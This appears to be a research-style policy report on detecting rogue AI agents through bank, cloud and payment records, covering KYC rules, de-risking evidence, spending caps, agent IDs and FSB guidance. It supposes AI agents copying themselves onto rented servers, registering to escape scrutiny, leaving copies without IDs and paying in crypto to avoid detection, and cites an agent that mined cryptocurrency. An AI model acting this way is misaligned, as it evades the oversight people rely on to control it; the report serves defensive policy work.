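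The proposal, on which comments were due by April 2024, appears to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy of the text from March 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) includes a separate rule on the cloud supply chain in its highlights of the bureau's agenda, but not this one. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) doesn't include a final version among the leading developments either.

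The identity rule was probably still only a proposal late in 2026, though none of these lists is exhaustive and Miller & Chevalier expected the bureau to issue more rules in the second half of the year. In January 2025, President Trump revoked part of the rule's legal basis, the 2023 executive order behind the reports on AI training. The identity checks rest on an order he signed in 2021, so Commerce could still adopt them.

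A final rule might have little effect without enforcement. Egan and Heim write that US regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied until one received a $500,000 penalty.

### Lessons from illicit mining

Cloud companies already look for one kind of unauthorised computing, in which criminals break into customers' accounts to mine cryptocurrency and leave the owners with the bill. Mining usually keeps processors busy for long periods and uses well-known programs that contact well-known internet addresses. Security software can look for these signs without payment data, and similar alerts exposed the mining by Alibaba's agent ROME.

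The alerts in that case caught an AI that nobody was looking for, which is encouraging, but mining is unusually easy to describe in advance. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that detection rules written by people for known threats had worked better than automatic searches for anything unusual. A rogue AI that used its servers to run an AI model would be running the same kind of program as many honest customers, so a rule that detected the program would flag those customers too.

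Billing records could help detect rogue AI activity. If a design company that had never rented AI chips suddenly rented fifty, the change would stand out regardless of what program the chips were running. The cloud provider could call the company to ask about it, as a bank does about an unusual payment.

### Stolen, authorised and local computing

An AI that steals computing power makes no payment that a bank could match with a server. The first financial sign might be the victim's bill at the end of the month, and copies that doubled every ten days would have multiplied eightfold by then. The cloud provider could notice much sooner. The cybersecurity director expected the most visible signs to be sudden rises in chip use and hardware added without authorisation.

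Criminals who hijack computers have repaired the weakness they used to break in, to shut out rivals. Such a repair would therefore be a sign of a break-in rather than of an AI, although Bollinger and colleagues also suggest that a rogue AI might make one for the same reason and that human attackers do nothing comparable.

In the authorised-account case, combining the bank's and cloud provider's records would show a permitted purchase on a permitted account. The company could do better by matching every server on the bill with a task it had approved. A machine-learning engineer suggested another check to Bollinger and colleagues. If a programming agent runs code continuously but saves finished work less often, it may be working on something else or may just be stuck, and the company would want to know in either case.

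A model on someone's own computer leaves the fewest records. The bank sees a purchase from an electronics shop, and no model provider receives any traffic. Bollinger and colleagues think outsiders can see almost no traces. One of their interviewees, a software engineer, thought that models on machines costing less than $5,000 reasoned too poorly to be much of a threat. That may change as small models improve. A larger machine might need space in a commercial data centre, whose operator would know the tenant's name and power use but usually not what the machine was running.

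### Who could lawfully join the records

The operator of an agent can combine some of these records most easily, because it already receives its own card statements, cloud bills and reports of model use. It could compare them daily without any new law. This would help when an agent spends through an account it is authorised to use, but not if the account holder was knowingly working for a rogue AI.

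Some technology companies also hold several of these records. Amazon, for example, rents out servers, sells access to AI models and registers web addresses. Subject to privacy law and its promises to customers, it could search its records for accounts that kept renting new servers and using them to send more requests to a model, but it would not see where the customer's money came from.

The law limits how freely banks and cloud providers can combine their records. In the US, section 314(b) protects financial institutions that share suspicions, but an ordinary cloud provider isn't one. In the EU, each firm would need a legal ground under data-protection law to pass on personal data. Cloud providers would also need to share information with one another to recognise a customer who rented from several of them. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors,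 and they recommend official guidance on what it allows.

Investigators have the clearest authority to join records from different firms. Under the US Stored Communications Act, they can use a subpoena to obtain a cloud customer's name, address and means of payment, including a card or bank account number. They can then ask the bank about that account. They generally need a court order for more detailed usage records and a warrant for the contents of a customer's files. A provider may volunteer information in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. These powers are suited to tracing past activity, because they don't let investigators search every cloud customer for a rogue AI that nobody suspects.

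## Evidence on who loses access when banks avoid a risky group

A bank that can't tell a rogue AI from an honest agent could refuse to serve anyone who uses an agent. Regulators call it de-risking when a bank refuses or closes accounts for a whole group instead of judging each customer's risk. Banks have done this to remittance firms, charities and smaller foreign banks, and researchers have measured some of the consequences.

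### The bank's calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the design company's account earns its bank $400 a year and that checking the company's payments costs $250. The bank also sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that the account will lead to a $2 million penalty, an expected cost of $200. If R is the revenue, D the cost of the checks, p the chance of a penalty and F its size, the account is worth keeping only when:

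R > D + pF

Here the costs come to $450, so the bank gains $50 a year by closing the account. The company might lose $20,000 of work while it looks for another bank, but the bank doesn't bear that cost.

Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, similarly describe a bank weighing the cost of checks against the risk of a penalty and choosing the amount of checking that makes the total cost lowest. When regulators start to treat a group as riskier, that amount rises and some customers become unprofitable. At one British bank they cite, extra checks on a correspondent account, which one bank holds for another, could add £7,000 to £20,000 to a maintenance cost that was normally no more than £2,400.

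Examiners can also criticise a bank in hindsight for keeping a customer who turns out badly. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* cites fear of such criticism as a common reason for rejecting whole groups, and adds that no firm has faced enforcement for filing too many suspicious activity reports.

The US Treasury concluded that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions to avoid risky groups (*Treasury Department Announces 2023 De-Risking Strategy*, 2023). The law firm Davis Polk objects that this plays down compliance costs and the fear of enforcement (*Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*). The disagreement is partly about labels, since the Treasury counts compliance costs as part of profitability. But if compliance costs (D) and fear of enforcement (F) drive most closures, regulators can do more about them than if revenue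 (R) is simply too low. *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025) gives some support to Davis Polk's view, finding that money-laundering risk raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement.

### Payments to countries on a warning list

FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix weaknesses in their controls on money laundering. The list doesn't restrict payments, so any fall in payments after a country is listed reflects how banks and their customers respond to the warning.

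Collin and colleagues used monthly counts of payments sent through SWIFT between 2004 and mid-2014. After a country joined the list, the number of payments it received from the rest of the world fell by 7–10%, but the number it sent did not change consistently. The researchers found no sign that the fall was largest for payments from countries with strict rules, a pattern one might expect if fear of regulators caused the fall. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the penalty explanation.

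*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) covers 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list. After a country was listed, banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. Effects on outflows were smaller and less reliable. Only 40–70% of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list. Lagarda and Verastegui suggest that banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

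Several earlier studies found little or no effect, including one of 38 tax havens and another of 126 countries. Lagarda and Verastegui argue that the annual data in those studies were too coarse to show an effect, and that banks often adjust before the official listing. They may be right, but they also note that estimates for blacklisted countries change with the sample and the definition of a listing, so the size of the effect is still uncertain.

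Stricter controls can bring benefits as well as exclude people, and some of the missing money may have been criminal. Lee, Fracassi and Roukny estimate in *No Country for Dirty Money?* that stronger standards reduced trade between countries by 4%, mostly in categories that launderers can easily misuse. Foreign direct investment rose by 8% and detected laundering cases by 37%, though they found no measurable effect on fraud or trafficking.

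A warning can reduce access to banking without banning anything, and this is the most relevant result for agent users. If FinCEN described agent-run accounts as high risk, banks might close some of them even if FinCEN also told banks to judge each customer separately. The partial recovery after delisting suggests that withdrawing the warning might not restore all the accounts.

### Lost correspondents, remittance firms and charities

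Most banks can't send money directly to every country, so they rely on correspondent banks to pass payments on. The number of active correspondents fell by 22% between 2011 and 2019, and by more in emerging markets and small island states, according to the BIS. By 2022 the number of correspondent relationships had fallen by about a quarter, and the decline has since slowed, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience*.

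Smets (2025), in *Cross-border payments*, reports that total payment volumes rose even as correspondent banks withdrew, and that costs are higher in countries with less access to these banks. A rising total can therefore hide the loss of service to particular customers.

Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, measured what happened to exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey when local banks lost correspondent banks. They compared firms near a branch of an affected bank with similar firms in places without one. Firms near those branches were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export in the year of the loss and 35.2 points less likely after four years. Their exports were 53.2% lower after two years, and they employed 11.8% fewer people after four.

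These effects are very large, but another local problem could account for part of the gap, even though the researchers allowed for local credit conditions and found no clear difference in export trends before the losses. The firms had not necessarily done anything suspicious or even banked with the affected branch. The results suggest that many couldn't simply switch banks. *Broken Relationships*, a later version of the paper by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, finds especially significant declines among small and medium-sized firms.

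The evidence on remittance firms and charities comes mostly from surveys and individual cases. The Treasury lists smaller money-transfer firms and charities working in high-risk countries among the groups that de-risking affects most. Just Security's *Treasury is taking a more proactive approach to bank de-risking* describes how nearly all banks chose not to serve Somali-American money transmitters. Each bank may have had a defensible reason, but together their decisions left these firms without adequate banking. Collin and colleagues cite an Australian report that attributed falls in remittances to Somalia and five Asian countries in 2014 and 2015 to de-risking. None of this evidence shows how many of the excluded customers were involved in crime.

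### Policy on account closures

In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on fair banking that required federal regulators to remove "reputational risk" from their guidance and manuals, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Guarantees Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025). It also required them to look for banks that had closed accounts for political or other unlawful reasons, and to respond with measures such as fines (Texas Bankers Association's *Trump signs executive order to curb de-banking practices*).

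Two bank regulators, the FDIC and the OCC, followed with a rule that took effect in June 2026. Their examiners may no longer criticise a bank over reputation risk, meaning bad publicity that isn't clearly and directly related to its finances or operations. The rule doesn't force a bank to serve anyone (Mondaq, *FDIC And OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use Of Reputation Risk*). Another new rule from the same regulators makes it harder in general to formally criticise banks (Sanneh, 2026, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*). That may reduce the expected penalty for keeping an unusual customer.

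In October 2026, the OCC published its review of the nine largest national banks, after examining nearly 100,000 complaints. National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices* reports that the OCC found vague policies that restricted lawful industries, including digital assets. The policies may have hurt smaller businesses most, while exceptions protected profitable customers. Some banks had given customers reputation-risk scores, but the OCC couldn't establish that the scores measured the risk effectively. A score for suspected AI control could have the same weakness.

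The review was not a legal ruling, and experts in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) see political motives behind it. Its account of why banks acted therefore deserves more caution than its finding that the policies existed.

These reforms would give people who use AI agents limited protection. A bank could still refuse them if it feared fraud or couldn't verify who authorised a payment, since both concern its finances or operations. The head of the OCC says banks should judge customers by objective, risk-based criteria. That standard would make a blanket ban on agents harder to defend than a decision about one account.

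The United Kingdom has focused on the procedure for closing accounts. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, banks must generally give customers 90 days' notice before closing an account, up from two months, and explain why. Exceptions include suspected serious crime. Longer notice gives an honest firm time to find another bank, but it could also help a rogue AI that earned its money lawfully. If the number of its copies doubled every ten days, there would be 512 times as many after 90 days.

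### Who would lose an agent-run account

None of these studies covers accounts run by AI agents, so the likely effects have to be inferred from the bank's calculation and the experience of other groups. Both suggest that the least profitable customers would lose access, and they are not necessarily the riskiest.

Suppose an account earns a bank $150 a year and its agent sets off six alerts. Each alert takes half an hour to review and costs the bank $30, so the bank spends $180 and loses money on the account even if every payment is innocent. A large company could set off the same alerts and still be well worth keeping as a customer. Small firms would be more likely to lose their accounts, as they seem to have been in the OCC's review.

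Developers would probably have a similar problem. Testing an agent can produce failed payments, many tiny purchases and sudden changes in spending, which a monitoring system could flag as unusual. A developer at a large company could test through the company's account, but a student or a two-person start-up might have no other account if the bank closed theirs.

A ban on agents could also make people who use them because of a disability less independent. Someone who can't easily operate a banking app might let an agent pay the rent and order food, and a ban would make them depend on a relative or carer again. Disability law in the US and UK generally requires businesses to make reasonable adjustments, so these customers could ask for an exception. But they might have to disclose a medical condition to get one, and the bank might not know to ask about it.

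### The incentive to hide an agent

Unlike countries, which can't hide from FATF, customers can often avoid mentioning an agent to their bank. Suppose a bank closes 20% of the accounts whose owners declare an agent, and discovers and closes 5% of those whose owners hide one. If a closure costs an operator $5,000, the expected cost is $1,000 for declaring the agent and $250 for hiding it. Declaring would cost less than hiding only if discovery cost the operator more than $20,000. The bank could also make declaring cost less by closing fewer declared accounts. At a closure rate of 2%, the expected cost of declaring would be $100.

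If operators hid their agents from banks, the warning system would be weakened most in cases where the agent uses an authorised account. A bank's best response to a strange purchase is often to call the operator, but an operator who had hidden the agent would have a reason to say that everything was fine. The operator might also hesitate to report an agent that started buying servers for itself.

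Concealment by honest operators would also make a rogue AI harder to find in the earned-money case. Suppose five rogue AIs are using accounts that supposedly belong to human freelancers. If 1,000 honest operators have failed to declare their agents, about 1 in 200 undeclared agents is rogue. If 500,000 honest operators are hiding theirs, the share falls to about 1 in 100,000, and the fact that an agent is undeclared is very weak evidence that it is rogue.

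The evidence that exclusion drives financial activity out of sight is fairly weak. Rosenberg (2023), in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*, told other governments that de-risking pushes financial activity out of the regulated system. BIS researchers have warned of the same danger, according to Central Banking's *BIS research finds 20% drop in active correspondent banks*. But Lagarda and Verastegui's currency data leave out money-transfer firms and stablecoins, so they don't show whether the missing payments moved there or stopped.

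Hiding an agent may also become difficult. Websites can already recognise some agents, and an operator who lies to a bank risks penalties beyond a closed account. Those penalties would work better if honest operators could expect to keep their accounts, because operators would then have little to gain by hiding an agent.

### Spending caps and tiered accounts

Banks still have a good argument for limiting accounts they don't understand, because a limit reduces the damage an agent can do even when nobody can tell whether it is rogue. The Treasury's definition of de-risking also excludes a considered decision about the risk a customer poses, so a bank that assessed an agent's account and limited its spending would not be de-risking.

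A spending cap could restrict the agent without closing its account. The table applies an invented cap of $100 a day to the running costs from earlier examples.

| What the rogue AI runs | Approximate cost per day | Accounts needed under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| One cheap agent | $24 | 1 |
| One very active agent that pays a model provider | $75 | 1 |
| One copy of a very large model on rented machines | $3,100–$4,600 | 31–46 |
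| A thousand cheap agents | $24,000 | 240 |

The cap would make growth depend on opening more accounts, each of which might require an identity check and a human helper, but it would not stop a single agent or warn anyone about it. The cap would have to apply to each operator across all banks, because otherwise an AI could spread its spending among them. It would also not limit computing that the AI stole or bought with crypto from its own wallet.

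Tiered accounts would let honest customers spend above the cap. A new agent might start at $100 a day, and its operator could get a higher limit by explaining what the agent buys and naming someone who can switch it off. The bank could ask questions when the operator applies, before the money is spent. The design company could get its $9,000 server bill approved by showing the contract for the animated film, although it might lose the job if the bank took a week to answer.

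The lowest tier would have to be useful enough that people were willing to declare their agents. A cap of $5 a day would block an ordinary grocery order and give a disabled customer who shops through an agent a reason to hide it. The bank could instead let regular payments to approved shops and landlords exceed the cap, while keeping a low limit on new payees and computing purchases. That would restrict the spending a rogue AI most needs, but developers would still face more delays than other customers because they also buy computing.

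## Proposals to make AI agents visible through payment systems

A bank can cap what agents spend only if it knows which accounts they run. Researchers have proposed giving agents IDs to show to banks, shops and other services, and card networks have begun to mark agents' payments. If nearly all legitimate agents could be identified in these ways, a bank could focus its search for rogue agents on the rest.

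### What an agent's ID would record

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) compares three ways to learn who uses AI agents, and where, how and why: identifiers for agents, real-time analysis of their activity, and logs that can be consulted later. The researchers did not call for immediate adoption of any of these because they thought the effects on privacy and the concentration of power needed more study.

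*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an ID that combines a unique string with information about the agent, such as the company that runs it, its safety tests and any past incidents. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which is used to look up the aircraft's maintenance history. Each ID belongs to an "instance", roughly one user's continuous session with an AI system, so a bank could distinguish one rogue agent from thousands of honest ones running on the same model.

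An ID could also list other instances an agent had created. If the design company's purchasing agent started 50 copies and each copy's ID pointed back to it, an investigator who found one copy could look for the others. But this works only if something attaches an ID to each new copy, and a rogue agent that set up copies on servers it rented would have no reason to give them IDs.

A shop also needs to know that an ID is genuine. Chan and colleagues describe three threats: an attacker could alter an ID on its way to the shop, invent one in someone else's name, or attach a real one to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption deals with the first, and a digital signature from the issuer deals with the second. Dealing with the third requires a technical link between the ID and what the agent sends.

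Other proposals would register models or check agents' credentials. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and two co-authors proposed that the government keep a national registry of large AI models. The registry would help officials keep track of developers, but a bank would learn little from it about a particular account. "Know your agent" checks are closer to a bank's identity checks on customers. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, gives the example of Skyfire, whose system links an agent's identity and credentials to a directory of services and to its payments.

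The table compares these proposals with the card networks' schemes. The last column is partly inferred from who would control each record.

| Record | What it would contain | Who would hold it | Who could probably withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID for one agent | A unique string, with details such as tests, incidents and related agents | The company running the agent, which could show parts of it to others | The company that signs the ID |
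| National model registry | Large models and their developers | A government agency | The agency |
| Know-your-agent service | The agent's identity and credentials | The firm running the service | That firm |
| Card network's agent credential | The card, the agent and the user's limits | The card network and the bank that issued the card | The network, the bank or the cardholder |

Shops that required IDs would turn away an agent whose ID had been withdrawn, but the agent would keep running until somebody stopped its servers or its money ran out.

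### How a card payment carries an agent's mark

Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025. If a design company wants its agent to buy stock photographs with the company card, Mastercard first registers the agent. The company then links its card and sets limits on what the agent may buy. Mastercard issues a token, a substitute card number that is tied to this agent and useless to anyone who copies it.

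When the agent finds a photograph, it gives the shop the token and a one-time code. The shop sends both through the card network in the usual way. Mastercard recognises the token, matches it to the real card and asks the company's bank to approve the payment, so the bank can learn that an agent is paying. If the company later stops trusting the agent, it can cancel the token and keep its card.

Three other schemes from 2025 put the mark in different places:

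- With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs its requests to a shop's website. The shop checks the signature against a public key, which tells it that the visitor is an approved agent and not an unknown bot.
- Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's permission in signed "mandates". A user who will be away can sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price, and a separate mandate tells the card network and bank that an agent took part.
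- In the protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, the user approves a purchase in a chat, and the shop receives a payment token limited to that seller and a maximum amount.

These marks can show that an agent is paying and that a user gave it some authority, but not whether the agent still has the goals its user intended.

A search for rogue AI would depend on the share of customers' agents that carry a mark, but many adoption figures for late 2026 measure something else. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), for example, cites a Cambridge survey about agents that financial firms use themselves, for work such as fraud detection and customer service. In that survey, 52% of respondents from the financial sector reported active use of agents, but more than half of those, 29% of all respondents, were only running pilots.

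### How registration changes the arithmetic

In the earlier example of a million agent accounts, ten of them rogue, the test wrongly flagged 1% of the legitimate accounts, so only 9 of its 10,009 flags were correct.

If 99% of the legitimate agents register and the bank excludes them from screening, about 10,000 legitimate agents remain, along with the 10 rogue ones. The same test then flags about 100 legitimate agents and 9 rogue ones, so precision rises from 0.09% to about 8%. At half an hour per flag, an analyst could check them all in about 55 hours instead of 5,000.

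If r is the share of legitimate agents that register, the earlier formula becomes:

precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − r)(1 − b))

As before, b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate.

| Legitimate agents registered | Legitimate agents left to search | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 999,990 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 5,000 | 0.18% |
| 90% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
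| 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 10 | 47% |

Most of the gain in precision comes from signing up the last few per cent of legitimate agents. A voluntary scheme that signed up half of all legitimate agents would only double the precision, and the bank would still have 5,000 false flags to check.

The calculation assumes that the bank can recognise unregistered agents as agents. If its detector mistook 1% of the 49 million human-run accounts for agents, as in the earlier example, it would add 490,000 accounts to the unregistered group. If the test for rogue AI wrongly flagged 1% of those accounts too, precision would fall from 8% to about 0.2%.

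It also assumes that no rogue AI registers. If five of the ten did, the bank would set them aside with the honest agents and could find at most the other five, and precision would be about 4%. A rogue AI would have a reason to register if registered agents faced less scrutiny.

The bank could reduce this risk by keeping registered agents under a stricter test. The strict test in the earlier example caught 20% of rogue accounts and wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 legitimate accounts. Applied to the 990,000 registered agents, it would produce about 100 false flags and catch, on average, one of the five rogue agents among them.

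Agents that stay unregistered may also be unusual in other ways. Some would belong to students testing software or to people who dislike registration. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of them instead of 1%, it would produce 500 false flags and its precision would be below 2%.

### A registered agent that goes wrong

In the authorised-account case, the rogue agent is already registered. The design company registers its purchasing agent honestly, and the agent behaves well for months before it starts renting servers for copies of itself. Its ID is genuine, its token works and its payments are correctly signed. If the bank had excluded registered accounts from monitoring, it would no longer be checking this one.

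Zhang and colleagues list "misuse under valid authorization" among the main unsolved problems in payments between agents. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, a review of the same field, Gong (2026) argues that checking whether a person or account had authority to pay is no longer enough, and that someone must also establish whether each economically important step stayed within what the user wanted.

More detailed permissions would help. Zhang and colleagues distinguish rules about which actions an agent may take, limits on individual transactions, and rules that depend on circumstances, such as the total spent so far. If the company allows purchases of up to $500 each, the agent could still spend $9,000 on servers over a month, but a monthly limit of $1,000 would prevent that. One design in their survey also stores proof of the user's instructions on a blockchain, so that software can check each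 payment against them.

If a company needs $9,000 of servers a month and permits its AI agent to rent them from a particular supplier, the agent could rent those servers and use them to run copies of itself. The payment would match the permission, so only someone who knew what the servers were running could tell that anything was wrong. The copies could also copy themselves. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created another agent.

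Registration could still help the bank reach the right person. Chan and colleagues note that it may not be clear whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning AI system, and an ID could supply a name and phone number. If the number of AI copies were doubling every ten days and the bank reached that person within a day of its alert, the number would have grown by only about 7% in that time.

### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

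The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has recommended controls that deal more directly with misuse of an authorised account. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft published for consultation on 10 June, suggests that financial firms give each of their agents an identifier. It also suggests that firms:

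- require one or two people to approve an agent's payments above a set value;
- keep agents from using payment systems directly, so that a person has to carry out the payment;
- keep a record of every transaction an agent makes;
- give agents and the agents they create only the access they need;
- look for agents that use more tools or data than their task requires.

The draft treats unauthorised action as a real risk. It warns that agents can take hundreds of intermediate steps, that people can't realistically watch them all as they happen, and that some actions may be irreversible. It also recommends investigating staff who approve every request.

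Requiring human approval for payments above a set value would limit large losses more than it would expose small rogue agents. If the threshold were $1,000, an agent that costs $24 a day to run could pay its daily bill indefinitely without approval. A person who carried out every payment would see those bills, but the firm would then lose much of the convenience of using an agent.

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it says that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. These triggers could be more useful than a simple value threshold if they included events such as an agent's first purchase of computing power.

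The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it instead warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change with new tools or prompts. A check made when an agent registers could therefore be out of date within weeks.

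The guidance isn't binding, and GFMA (2026), an association of large financial firms, told the FSB that the guidance's practices and case studies should not become prescriptive rules. The guidance is also about AI that financial firms adopt for their own use. It might prompt a bank to give its own trading agent an identifier, but the design company's agent belongs to a customer, so to identify it the bank would have to rely on the card networks' marks or on what the company told it.

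### Surveillance, control and payments outside the scheme

An ID that works at every shop could reveal a lot about its user. If someone's agent pays the rent, orders medicine and books travel under one ID, anyone who can combine the records can track much of that person's life. Chan and colleagues reply that different parties could see different parts of an ID. They suggest that the user's identity may belong in an ID only when the stakes are high, and that perhaps only government authorities should see it. But they accept that anyone who obtains a user's identity could pass it on, and that a data breach could make it public.

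This objection is much stronger against a detailed ID than against a simple mark. For the gain in precision, the bank only needs to know whether an agent is registered. It already knows its customer, so it doesn't need to see the agent's instructions or the purchases it makes through other banks. Investigators tracing a rogue AI's copies would want more information, which is a reason to keep the details with the company that runs the agent and require legal authority to see them.

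Registration would also give power to whoever runs the register. If Visa and Mastercard decided which agents could pay by card, a start-up they rejected might lose all its business. They could also favour agents from their commercial partners. Chan and colleagues recommend that services still admit agents without IDs, though they suggest payment services could limit how often such agents make transactions. They also point out that encrypted web connections became normal without a central enforcer, because browsers and search engines promoted them.

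The example of encrypted websites is only partly reassuring, because they depend on certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a site's identity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) says a system of agent IDs would need to avoid the known problems with these authorities. It also notes that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. Several competing registers would reduce the power of any one of them, but a rogue AI would then need to fool only the least careful. A limit on unregistered agents could also shut out small developers if it was set too low.

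The scheme would cover only payments that pass through it. Gong notes that software can control a wallet on a public blockchain without the identity checks that a regulated bank requires. A rogue AI could therefore avoid registration by earning and spending crypto, if it found a supplier of computing power that accepted crypto.

Legitimate agents also have reasons to leave card systems such as Agent Pay. Zhang and colleagues argue that these systems are poorly suited to frequent small payments because each payment needs its own authorisation. An agent that buys data for a cent at a time may instead use x402, which lets it pay in stablecoins. If a tenth of all legitimate agents paid this way and stayed unregistered, a monitor that searched both bank accounts and crypto wallets could do no better than the 90% row of the table, where precision is 0.9%.

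Proponents would answer that sellers can make many of these agents visible again. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* considers separate channels for agents' internet traffic, which services could use to require IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest rewarding agents that show an ID, for example by letting them skip the puzzles that keep bots off websites. For a rogue AI, the most important sellers are the companies that rent out computers. If they asked every customer's agent for an ID, however the customer paid, a rogue AI with its own crypto wallet would still have to identify itself, steal an ID or find a company that didn't ask.
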